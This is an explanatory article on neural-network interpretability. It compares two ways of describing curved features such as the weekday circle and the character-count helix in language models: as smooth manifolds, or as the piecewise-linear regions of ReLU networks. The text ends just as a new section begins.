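# Curved features in ReLU networks: one smooth shape or many linear pieces?

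## Background: a ring carried by eight ReLU units

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU networks are neural networks that use this function as their nonlinearity. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies the ReLU. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Because weighted sums are linear and the graph of the ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, the whole network computes a piecewise-linear function. Its input space divides into regions with flat sides, and within each region the output is an affine function of the input (a linear map plus a constant).

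Researchers usually investigate what a trained network has learned by studying its activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. The activations of one layer form a point in a space with one dimension per unit. For many inputs that differ in a single respect, the points sometimes fall along a curve or across a surface. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate, for instance, which day comes five days after Friday. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) reports that most of the seven models examined represent 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky on something like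 a sphere. A linear fit to the activations predicted the positions of objects left out of the fit with a median error of 12° to 21° at best.

A feature manifold is a curve or surface whose points represent the values of one variable. Berdnikov and Liokumovich use the term for low-dimensional submanifolds of activation space that correspond to a specific concept. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, add that each manifold occupies its own subspace, so the full activation is a sum of contributions from the features present in the input.

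A circle is curved everywhere, but a ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at corners. The very small network below illustrates how such a function can still represent a circle. Its numbers come from direct calculation, not from a published source.

### Eight units in the plane

Take a point x = (x₁, x₂) in the plane and eight vectors of length one, u₁ to u₈, that point outward from the origin at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°. Each vector belongs to one unit, which computes

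hᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·x).

The dot product uᵢ·x equals the length of x times the cosine of the angle between x and uᵢ. The units have no biases, so each one responds most strongly when x points along its vector, less as x turns away, and not at all once the angle reaches 90 degrees. The eight outputs form the code for x, a point in eight-dimensional space.

Each unit switches on or off at its boundary, the line through the origin perpendicular to its vector. The eight units have only four boundaries because units with opposite vectors share one. For example, the 0° and 180° units both switch at the vertical axis. These four lines divide the plane into eight 45° sectors. Inside a sector no unit switches, and the only units on are the four whose vectors lie within 90° of x.

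In the sector between 0° and 45°, the units at 0°, 45°, 90° and 315° are on, and their outputs are x₁, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, x₂ and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The other four units output zero. These eight outputs make up the complete affine map for the sector, and its constant part is zero because the units have no biases. At the point (0.8, 0.6), which lies on the unit circle at about 37°, the four active units output 0.8, 0.990, 0.6 and 0.141.

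An input's activation pattern is the list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. A linear region, or polytope, is a set of inputs with the same activation pattern, so the network is one affine map there. The ring has eight linear regions, which are the eight sectors. The table gives the activation pattern for each sector, with 1 for on, 0 for off, and the units in order from 0° to 315°. The last two columns show what a later layer might compute from the code.

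| Sector | Units on | Activation pattern | Sum of hᵢuᵢ | Sum of hᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 45° | 315°, 0°, 45°, 90° | 11100001 | 2x | 2.414x₁ + x₂ |
| 45° to 90° | 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° | 11110000 | 2x | x₁ + 2.414x₂ |
| 90° to 135° | 45°, 90°, 135°, 180° | 01111000 | 2x | −x₁ + 2.414x₂ |
| 135° to 180° | 90°, 135°, 180°, 225° | 00111100 | 2x | −2.414x₁ + x₂ |
| 180° to 225° | 135°, 180°, 225°, 270° | 00011110 | 2x | −2.414x₁ − x₂ |
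| 225° to 270° | 180°, 225°, 270°, 315° | 00001111 | 2x | −x₁ − 2.414x₂ |
| 270° to 315° | 225°, 270°, 315°, 0° | 10000111 | 2x | x₁ − 2.414x₂ |
| 315° to 360° | 270°, 315°, 0°, 45° | 11000011 | 2x | 2.414x₁ − x₂ |

The same method works for a network of any depth, as Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) describe in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*. We run the network on an input, note which units are on, and replace the rows of the inactive units with zeros in every weight matrix and bias vector. Multiplying out what remains gives the affine map that the network applies to that input. The map holds wherever every unit stays in the same state, a region defined by linear inequalities. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) writes the whole network as a sum over activation patterns, with one affine map for each. It also notes that every continuous piecewise-linear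 function can be represented by some ReLU network.

Eight units have 2⁸ = 256 possible on-off patterns, but only eight occur in the ring (plus a few more on the boundary lines, where a unit is at exactly zero). A two-unit network that Sattelberg and colleagues examine shows why some patterns never occur. One unit switches on when x + y exceeds −1 and the other when x + y exceeds 0, so the second can never be on while the first is off. The other three patterns do occur, and they divide the plane into three bands.

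The ring is also unusually regular. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, recall the classical count of regions formed by flat boundaries in general position. In the plane, m lines form 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions, so eight lines placed at random would form 37. The ring has eight because its boundaries all pass through one point and coincide in pairs. This pairing also means that two units change state at each boundary, one turning off as its opposite turns on, whereas neighbouring regions in a generic network differ in a single unit.

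Whether the code determines x depends on the active units, because an inactive unit shows only that x lies on the wrong side of its line. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) shows that the code determines every x in the plane exactly when the vectors of the active units span the plane at every x. Meeting this condition takes at least four units. When the biases are zero, pairing each vector of a spanning set with its negative always meets it, and the ring consists of four such pairs. A ring of three units, 120° apart and without biases, fails. In an example from the paper, the points (½, √3/2) and (−½, √3/2) lie 60° apart on the unit circle but produce the same code. Only one unit responds to either point, and its output does not depend on horizontal position.

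### Two readouts of the same code

A readout is what a later layer computes from a representation. A later layer can compute many readouts from the ring's code, and two of them lead to opposite conclusions about its shape.

The first readout multiplies each unit's output by that unit's own vector and adds up the results. The units at 0° and 180° together contribute the horizontal part of x, with the 0° unit supplying it when x lies to the right and the 180° unit when x lies to the left. The other three opposite pairs work the same way. The total is therefore the sum of the projections of x onto four lines spaced 45° apart, which is exactly 2x. For the point (0.8, 0.6), the four active terms add up to (1.6, 1.2). Because the readout equals 2x in every sector, when x travels round a circle, the eight piecewise-linear units together produce an exact circle of twice the size.

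Hanin and Rolnick call a set of inputs with the same activation pattern an activation region, and they reserve "linear region" for the larger set over which the slope of the network's output stays constant. They show that a network always has at least as many activation regions as linear regions, and that in generic networks most activation regions have different slopes. Neighbouring activation regions can still have the same affine map, as they do in the ring with its first readout, which has eight activation regions but only one linear region in their strict sense. Much of the literature uses "linear region" for both. From here on, it means a set of inputs with the same units active, whether or not a neighbouring region has the same map.

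The second readout adds up the eight outputs, which gives an approximate measure of how far x is from the origin. Doubling x doubles the sum, but the sum also varies with the direction of x. Within a sector, it equals the dot product of x with the total of the four active uᵢ, a fixed vector of length 2.613 that points down the middle of the sector. On the unit circle, where an exact measure of distance would be constant, the sum ranges from 2.414 at each sector boundary to 2.613 in the middle of each sector, a variation of 8.2%. For (0.8, 0.6) it is 2.531.

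A level set of this readout is the set of points where the sum takes a given value. In each sector it is a straight segment perpendicular to the sector's midline, and the eight segments form a regular octagon. Using the condition "sum below 2.414" to pick out the unit disc would give the octagon inscribed in the unit circle. The octagon's area is 2√2, about 2.83, and the disc's is about 3.14, so the test misses 10% of the disc. The missed part consists of eight slivers just inside the circle, one in each sector.

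With 32 units spaced evenly around the circle, the variation falls to 0.5% and the 32-sided polygon leaves out 0.6% of the disc. Doubling the number of units cuts the error to about a quarter. The error never reaches zero with finitely many units, because the level sets of a piecewise-linear function of the plane have straight edges.

Networks that have to separate a disc from its surroundings behave like this second readout. *Origami in N dimensions* (Keup and Helias, 2022) describes a ReLU layer as folding its input. Its example network uses three hidden units to separate an inner class of points from an outer class around it, and the boundary is a roundish triangle. A flat cut through the folded data correctly classifies all of the inner class and 96.8% of the outer class. Keup and Helias expect a wider layer to produce a roundish polygon with more sides. *Explicit Neural Network Classifiers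 for Non-Separable Data* (Ewald, 2025) gives a construction in which three units make the two classes linearly separable, provided some triangle contains the inner class and excludes the outer. Ewald presents that first layer as a piecewise-linear version of the map from x to (x, ‖x‖²), the textbook way to make concentric data separable. The plain sum of the ring's outputs is similarly a piecewise-linear substitute for ‖x‖.

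Both readouts are linear functions of the same eight numbers, so a later layer can get either the circle or the octagon, depending on its weights. The code alone doesn't determine whether it is really a circle or an octagon.

### Where the bends come from

The ring shows that a piecewise-linear network can produce curves in its activations, not just chains of short straight pieces. Each piece of the function is linear, but the path of inputs can be curved, and a linear map can send a curved path to another curved path.

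A straight path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) crosses the boundary at 45° at its midpoint, (½, ½). Before the crossing, the 315° unit falls linearly from 0.707 to zero, where it stays. The 135° unit is zero until the crossing, then rises linearly to 0.707. The units at 0° and 90° change at a constant rate throughout, and the 45° unit stays at 0.707. In the eight-dimensional code, the path therefore becomes two straight segments that meet at a corner. The map is affine within each region, and affine maps send straight lines to straight lines, so any straight path becomes a polygonal one, with corners only at region boundaries.

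Such a corner is a kink, a point where a path crosses from one linear region to the next and its direction or slope can jump. The turning angle, which is the size of the jump in direction, matters later for estimating curvature.

As x moves round the unit circle, each active unit traces part of a cosine wave within a sector, and the code as a whole traces an eighth of a circle of radius √2. At each sector boundary the code kinks and begins another arc in a different plane of the eight-dimensional space, so the full circle becomes eight arcs joined at eight kinks. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, state in passing the general rule that a ReLU network maps a smooth curve of inputs to a piecewise smooth curve with finitely many pieces. The pieces need not be straight. *Trajectory growth lower bounds for random sparse deep ReLU networks* (2019)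 illustrates the same situation with a circular path sent through a random ReLU network, and describes such one-dimensional paths as simple data manifolds.

So the code's roundness inside each sector comes from the data, since x was already moving in a circle, and its kinks come from the ReLUs. In the first readout, the kinks of the eight units cancel, leaving only the roundness of the data. In the second, with distance along the circle measured in radians, the sum falls towards each sector boundary, reaching a slope of −1, then rises from the boundary with a slope of +1. These eight kinks occur where the circle meets the corners of the octagon.

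The distinction matters in practice because the input to a layer deep inside a network may be curved for reasons unrelated to ReLUs. A language model begins by looking up each word in a table of vectors, and training can put the seven vectors for the days of the week anywhere, including evenly around a circle. This lookup happens before any ReLU is applied, so someone who finds a weekday circle in a later layer has learned little about whether ReLUs formed it. The table also contains only seven points for the weekdays, with no arc between them, so the analyst may have added the line that joins Monday to Tuesday in a plot.

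### Three kinds of pieces

Two researchers can agree that a curved representation is "made of pieces" and mean quite different things by it.

"Linear pieces" could mean the linear regions of the layers that build the representation. In the ring, these are the eight sectors of the input plane. They depend on the vectors uᵢ and determine where the code has kinks.

Another is the linear regions of the layers that read the representation, which lie in the space of the code. Suppose a ninth unit computes g = ReLU(h₁ + … + h₈ − 2.5), a crude detector for points far from the origin. In the eight-dimensional space of the code, its boundary is one flat hyperplane separating two reading regions, one where g is on and one where it is off. In the plane of x, the same boundary is an octagon that divides each of the eight sectors into an inner and an outer part. Hanin and Rolnick call such boundaries bent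 hyperplanes. They are flat inside each region of the earlier layers and can bend only where they meet an earlier unit's boundary. Sattelberg and colleagues show the effect in a network that separates a disc from the ring of points around it. The eight units of its first hidden layer have straight boundaries, boundaries in later layers bend where they cross earlier ones, and the output layer combines them into a piecewise-linear approximation of the circle.

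The building regions and the reading regions can divide the same curve at different points. As x goes round the unit circle, g is on for about 34° in the middle of each 45° sector and off near the boundaries. This adds sixteen kinks, none of them where the eight original units switch. With a threshold of 2 instead of 2.5, g would stay on all the way round, so the whole curve would lie in a single reading region and g would add no kinks.

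*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) proposes linear regions as a basic unit for explaining networks, and it uses reading regions to study hidden layers. Its "spline code" is the activation pattern of the units in layers L to L+K, and it divides the space of inputs to layer L. One figure shows a flat slice through the 40,768-dimensional input space of a late layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, with boundaries from every neuron between that layer and the output. If the figure had left out the last of these layers, the same activations would have fallen into fewer regions. A count of the linear regions along a curve therefore means little unless we know which layers it includes.

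The remaining meaning of "piece" comes from sparse autoencoders and has no direct connection with the network's own ReLUs. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network trained to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions at a time, drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each of these directions is called a dictionary feature. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from an exact circle in the plane. With 4, 8 or 24 dictionary features, the autoencoder covered the circle with arcs, one for each feature, so larger dictionaries produced finer tilings. The points did not come from a network. The arcs reflect the size of the dictionary and the penalty that keeps the features sparse, and the eight arcs in the middle case are unrelated to the ring's eight sectors. Pieces of this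 kind also appear in language models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used ten dictionary features to rebuild a curve that tracks the number of characters in a line of text, and the rebuilt curve had mild kinks near each feature.

Evidence about one kind of piece does not apply to the others. If a dictionary breaks a circle into twelve arcs, that does not mean the circle was built from twelve linear regions. A smooth fit through a set of activations is also poor evidence of how many reading regions the curve crosses.

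Exact linear regions exist only where the activation function is piecewise linear. Many language models, including GPT-2, use smooth alternatives such as GELU, which follows the ReLU closely for large inputs but rounds off the corner at zero. These networks have no regions in which a fixed set of units is simply on and the rest off, so there is no exact affine map to write down. Black and colleagues suggest that "soft" polytopes can extend their approach to GELU and the similar function Swish, and they applied it to GPT-2. This is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how many units are near the rounded corner for the inputs in question. Language models also contain attention and normalisation steps, which are not piecewise linear. Most of the best-known feature manifolds, including the weekday circle, come from models like these. They are good evidence that curved representations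 occur, but much weaker evidence about how a curve relates to exact linear regions. Studying that relationship requires networks with ReLUs.

### The question

The disagreement over curves and pieces is part of a wider one about what a "feature" is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several meanings that interpretability researchers give the word: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or a component of a circuit. It attributes the ambiguity to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

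There are two main candidate accounts of a curved representation in a ReLU network. The smooth account treats it as one curve with a coordinate along it. For the ring, this takes one sentence: the layer holds a point on a circle, and the angle is the coordinate. The piecewise account lists the linear regions involved and the affine map in each. For the ring, this is the table of eight rows.

The smooth account is exact for the first readout, and the table gives the same map eight times. For the second, the smooth account predicts a constant radius and is wrong by up to 8.2%, with errors that repeat every 45°. The table shows this period, which knowing only the circle gives no reason to expect. Whether an error of 8.2% matters depends on what the network does with the sum, and the error would be much smaller with 32 units.

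The readout a trained network uses has to be inferred, and the evidence from language models is mixed. Engels and colleagues report that the circles they found respect a continuous notion of time, which suggests that positions between two days are meaningful. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekday circle and finds little sign that the arcs between the days encode meaningful intermediate states. It interprets the same arrangement as seven separate spokes and warns that a smooth fitted shape need not imply a meaningful continuum. The models in this dispute lack exact linear regions, so the dispute is more about whether the curve is real than about whether linear pieces explain it better.

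When part of what a ReLU network represents looks like a circle or another smooth curve, we can describe the same activations as a single curve or as the linear pieces that make it up. We can compare the two descriptions directly and ask which better explains what the network does with those activations.

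## The case for one smooth feature

Researchers who favour the smooth account treat a curve in activation space as a single unit of explanation. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls geometric structures "the data structures of neural networks". One of its examples is a small network that predicts the next frame of a simulation in which a car rolls in a valley. When the researchers plotted the network's encodings of images with the car at different positions, the points formed a string, with neighbouring positions next to each other. A single number, the distance along the string, can therefore replace the whole list of activations. Moving the activations along the string also moved the car in the predicted image. The wider claim is that later layers compute with such a curve as a whole, so describing the curve also describes much of the computation.

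Another of Goodfire's examples is a curve in a language model, made up of words that rhyme more or less well with "-ore" and running from "door" through "car" to "wire". The researchers list the 23 sparse-autoencoder features that rebuild this curve, with automatically generated labels such as words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and party names in legal opinions. They say that the features "shatter" the curve and hide what it is about. This understates a little how much the labels reveal. Although none of them mentions rhyme, 17 of the 23 concern words containing the letters "or", and someone who read them together might come close to working out what the curve represents.

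### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed evidence for the smooth account concerns line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025) examines how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. A language model receives text as tokens (words or fragments of words) that carry no explicit information about their length. To break a line correctly, the model has to track the number of characters since the last newline, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from prose passages and rewrapped them at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

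They began with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers, with ten million dictionary features. Ten of them track the character count. One is active between roughly 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate where in the overlap the count lies, so ten features can cover 150 counts.

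The researchers then averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which points vary most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the averages. In this six-dimensional subspace, the averages follow a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three directions. On the smooth account, the representation is a position on this curve, and the character count is its coordinate.

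Two interventions tested whether the subspace affects what Haiku does. Deleting it raised the prediction error substantially only where the next token was a newline. In the more precise test, the researchers used a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long. At three early layers, they edited the activations on the last two tokens by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for a different one. Making this change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. This shows that the subspace carries the count, but it fits either description of the subspace's contents, as a curve or as ten overlapping features.

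The attention heads are a better argument for the curve. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It scores each earlier token by the dot product of a "query" vector computed from the current token and a "key" vector computed from the earlier one. Haiku stores line widths at newline tokens, and these widths form a second curve. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate one curve onto the other so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly larger than i. The score therefore peaks when the line is almost full. The same query and key matrices do this for every width, so one rotation and one offset describe how the head handles every count.

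The method works only if the count occupies several dimensions. If the count and the width each occupied only one dimension, the score would be their product, which rises steadily with the count and does not peak near the end of the line.

A single boundary head isn't precise enough, because it produces similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Haiku has several with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve that separates all the relevant values. Gurnee and colleagues report that after finding the first such head, they correctly predicted there must be others because one head's output lacked the necessary curvature. This favours the smooth account, since it helped them discover the other heads as well as summarise what they found.

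At the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary through the sum of their representations separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary identified newlines with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The smooth account is less convenient for explaining how Haiku builds the curve, because that explanation has to go through the heads one at a time. Each of the important heads in the first layer writes its output almost along a straight ray, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added. Five heads in that layer predict the count with an R² (the share of variance a prediction accounts for) of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

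### Ripples, kinks and the complexity tax

As the difference between two counts grows, the similarity between their activations on the counting curve falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing". In their explanation, a useful code for counts would make each count similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions, but six dimensions have room for only six mutually perpendicular directions, so the curve has to bend back and forth to keep distant counts apart.

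Gurnee and colleagues checked the explanation with a toy model, in which unit vectors placed around a circle had the ideal pattern of similarities in 150 dimensions. Projecting these vectors to the best five dimensions produced both the ripples and the ringing. In a simulation, 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled the rest, and they settled into a similar shape. The slogan "the count is the coordinate" doesn't specify where the 150 points lie, but this argument derives part of the answer from a general principle. Gurnee and colleagues note that the ripples can also be interpreted in terms of features, as interference between directions that share too few dimensions.

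The researchers rebuilt the curve from the ten count features. The result stayed close to the original, with mild kinks that they describe as "reminiscent of a spline approximation of a smooth curve". A spline is a curve made of simple pieces joined end to end. The kinks probably come from the crosscoder, whose features are each exactly zero below a ReLU-like threshold.

Gurnee and colleagues call the curve and the features "dual lenses on the same underlying object", and say that the ten features describe the count completely, apart from reconstruction error. They prefer the curve because it gives a simpler description. To describe a boundary head with features, we need a weight for every pairing of a count feature with a width feature, whereas the geometric description needs only a rotation and an offset. They call the difference a "complexity tax" and say that analysts who stop at the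 features "understand things in a needlessly complicated way".

The argument applies only where someone has already found the curve. The team first tried to understand line breaking using only probes and interventions, but made little progress because they didn't know that count and width were separate quantities or that Haiku stores the width at newlines. They learned where to look from the dictionary features. They also describe the geometric approach as time-consuming for researchers and hard to apply to concepts without an obvious numerical parameter. For the more semantic steps, such as predicting the next word, they relied on features throughout.

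### The same count in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so other researchers have looked for the curve in models that anyone can download. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) is the broadest attempt and used 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted between 12.3% and 19.7% of newlines correctly. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% correctly, although it is smaller than GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and T-Tech suggests that training data matters more here than size. The table gives results for four models, each at the layer where a linear probe recovered the count best. The last column is the share of steps from one count to the next in which the curve of averages, projected onto its first two principal components, turns in its usual direction.

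| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in first three components | Steps in the usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 57.7% |

Llama and Qwen have a clean helix. GPT-2, which can barely do the task, has a curve that changes direction almost as often as it keeps going. A probe on Haiku reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, whereas no open model's probe passed 0.87 or did best in the first two layers. Three components capture most of the variance in the open models, and the next three, where Haiku's curve has its more complex twists, are usually less consistent. The reproduction is therefore better evidence for the existence of a curve than for the details of its ripples, and it is purely correlational.

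Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence for Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. When they deleted the first three principal components of the count averages at layer 5, the model's line breaks became much less accurate. Deleting three random dimensions had no such effect.

Researchers have also found one curve rotated onto another in a different model. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct tracks the distance to a target length, for example when asked for a ten-word sentence. Three attention heads in layer 18 count down to the end. With random strings of 5 to 49 characters, the keys for the target length lay on one curve and the queries for the current position on another. The two curves matched best where the position equalled the target. Gurnee and Ameisen also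 worked on the Haiku study, so this is not a fully independent replication, but it used a different model and task.

Results for other ordered quantities are more mixed. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and numerical size in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found one-dimensional curves tiled by features when the model could compute the quantity locally from token identity. When the model had to combine information across positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

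### Averages, projections and hidden corners

Most of the curves described so far are averages projected with PCA, and both averaging and PCA can make a jagged code look smooth. In Haiku, probes for the count have a typical error of five characters. If the model's own estimate varies by that much, the average activation for a count of 42 mixes the codes for several neighbouring counts, and any corner narrower than a few characters disappears.

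PCA can remove kinks even without averaging, as a direct calculation on the previous section's ring of eight ReLU units shows. As x moves round the unit circle, the code has eight kinks. Its first two principal components account for 84% of the variance and trace an exact circle. The first four account for more than 99%. The plain sum of the eight outputs, which gave the octagon, depends on a single direction that carries about 0.04% of the variance. An analyst who kept 99% of the variance would discard that direction, although a later layer could still use it.

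Two findings suggest that the counting curve is more than an effect of the method, although neither would reveal small kinks. Todd and colleagues found that an ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance in unaveraged activations from individual tokens, so the overall shape is present in single examples. However, they viewed the tokens along three directions chosen with probes for the count and for its sine and cosine, which favours a helix, and almost a third of the variance remained unexplained. The second finding is the ringing in Haiku, which appears in similarities computed directly between activation vectors, before any projection.

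Todd and colleagues also found a limit to what the ideal curve explains. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to move its count representation closer to a perfect helix, without training it on correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. When they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell just slightly, to 12.9. Copying a different low-dimensional subspace, or activations from later layers, recovered much of the gain. Training towards the helix therefore improves behaviour, but mostly through changes to activations outside the helix coordinates.

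### Days, months and the times in between

Character counts provide 150 closely spaced points, but the days of the week provide only seven. Seven labels arranged in order round a centre form the corners of a heptagon whether the feature is one smooth shape or many linear pieces, and months form a twelve-sided figure in the same way. Testing continuity requires phrases that name a time between two labels. If the arc from Sunday to Tuesday represents the passage of time, "very early on Monday" should land on the Sunday side of Monday and "very late on Monday" on the Tuesday side.

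*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports a test of this kind on Mistral 7B, in which the points shifted in the expected directions. *Spokes, not a Ring* reports a larger version on Llama-3.1-8B that combined 22 clock times with each of the seven days. The directions were again as expected, but the shifts never exceeded 6.3°, whereas a day spread evenly over its share of a circle would extend about 26° either side of noon. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the points by similar amounts. Almost all the variation with clock time (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekday circle, and pushing the activation along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted. In tens of thousands of excerpts from ordinary web text, the weekday activations formed seven clusters with empty arcs between them.

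The case for a continuous ring is therefore weak for weekdays. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* also argues that the circle is a single feature, and this argument does not depend on smoothness. The paper calls a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and a code with a separate direction for each breed of dog an example of the second. The two coordinates of a circle fit neither case, since knowing one narrows the other to at most two values. Seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon would also be irreducible, so we can accept that the weekday representation is a single two-dimensional feature and still doubt that anything lies between Monday and Tuesday.

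A ring of twelve months found in a model is not necessarily the curve the model uses for arithmetic. Earlier work found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months using circles of period 2, 5 and 10, the same ones it uses for ordinary sums. Todd and colleagues built on this by fine-tuning the model to answer questions such as which month comes four months after June. Those circles became sharper, while circles of other periods hardly changed.

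### Dictionaries that break up a curve

If a curve is one feature, a dictionary that assigns each feature a single direction is a poor match for it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a dictionary can represent the curve instead. In the best case, called capture, a small fixed group of dictionary features is active everywhere on the curve, and their strengths serve as coordinates. Otherwise, the features tile the curve, each covering one stretch. The paper calls this shattering when the stretches barely overlap, and dilution when many partly redundant features overlap.

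On synthetic data made from circles, spheres, helices and other known shapes, capture worked best when about four features could be active at once. Results were less favourable on real activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, where Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder and found dilution. Reconstructions kept improving long after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions a curve occupied. The features rebuilt each curve as a piecewise-linear approximation, while a few principal components reproduced it smoothly. For calendar years, some features were active for one year in every ten, apparently tracking the last digit, and others encoded the decade.

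Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of this work, objects that when features are labeled individually, "each label may be locally accurate, but the global structure is missing". On a temperature curve, one feature's label describes cold weather and another's describes extreme heat. Both labels are right, but neither shows that the two features belong to the same scale.

Bhalla and colleagues put the pieces back together by fitting an Ising model, borrowed from physics, to measure which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other. Grouping features by these links recovered known curves for temperature and colour, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Engels and colleagues had found the weekday circle by grouping features with similar directions, but that method did not separate the curves properly in this comparison.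 Bhalla and colleagues consider regrouping a workaround. They are also cautious about the word "manifold", which they describe as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

A more direct solution is to change the dictionary. A block-sparse featurizer replaces single directions with small groups of directions, called blocks. For each input, it computes a set of coefficients for every block, keeps the few blocks whose coefficients are largest overall, and sets the others to zero. Coefficients within an active block can be positive or negative, so one two-dimensional block can represent a whole circle, with the cosine and sine of the angle as its coefficients. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has no negative coefficients, so it needs at least three directions to reach every point on the circle.

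Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, report that blocks recovered known shapes from synthetic mixtures much better than a sparse autoencoder did, even when they let the autoencoder use its best-matching directions. They also trained blocks with 16 dimensions on the image model DINOv3. A block rarely used more than four of them effectively, and the average was between two and four. (They applied the method to curve detectors in InceptionV1 too, which a later section covers.)

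The accompanying paper, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), compares the number of bits needed to describe DINOv3's activations at a given level of error. The version whose directions within each block are perpendicular gave the shortest description with blocks of two to four dimensions. The version without that restriction did best with blocks of one to three dimensions, where a one-dimensional block is an ordinary direction. The best block size therefore depends partly on the version used. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) notes that the released "group lasso" version differs from the textbook method of that name because it only keeps or drops whole blocks, while the textbook method also shrinks the coefficients it keeps.

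Block-sparse results are evidence that several dimensions belong together. They are weaker evidence that the feature is smooth, because a block is a flat subspace and can contain an octagon or seven clusters as easily as a circle. Goodfire researchers took part in the work on dictionaries, blocks and training towards a helix, so much of the 2026 evidence comes from one group that is developing geometric methods.

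None of the language models in this section is a ReLU network, so no exact linear regions underlie the counting curve or the weekday circle. The ten count features, the tiles on the temperature curve and the blocks come from dictionaries that analysts trained. Haiku's boundary heads are a good reason to prefer a curve to a list of dictionary features, but they are not evidence about how a curve compares with the exact linear regions of a ReLU network.

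## The case for the piecewise-linear description

The linear regions of a ReLU network follow from its weights alone, so two analysts who start from the same weights will always find the same regions. An analyst looking for a curve, however, has to choose which inputs to average, how many principal components to keep and what shape to fit. The regions also describe the network exactly, because it computes a single affine map within each region and the map can change only at the boundary. These are good reasons to start from the regions and to accept a curve only as something derived from them. But an exact description can still be too long to explain anything, so much of the debate is about whether anyone can reduce the regions to a usable number.

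### The network as a spline

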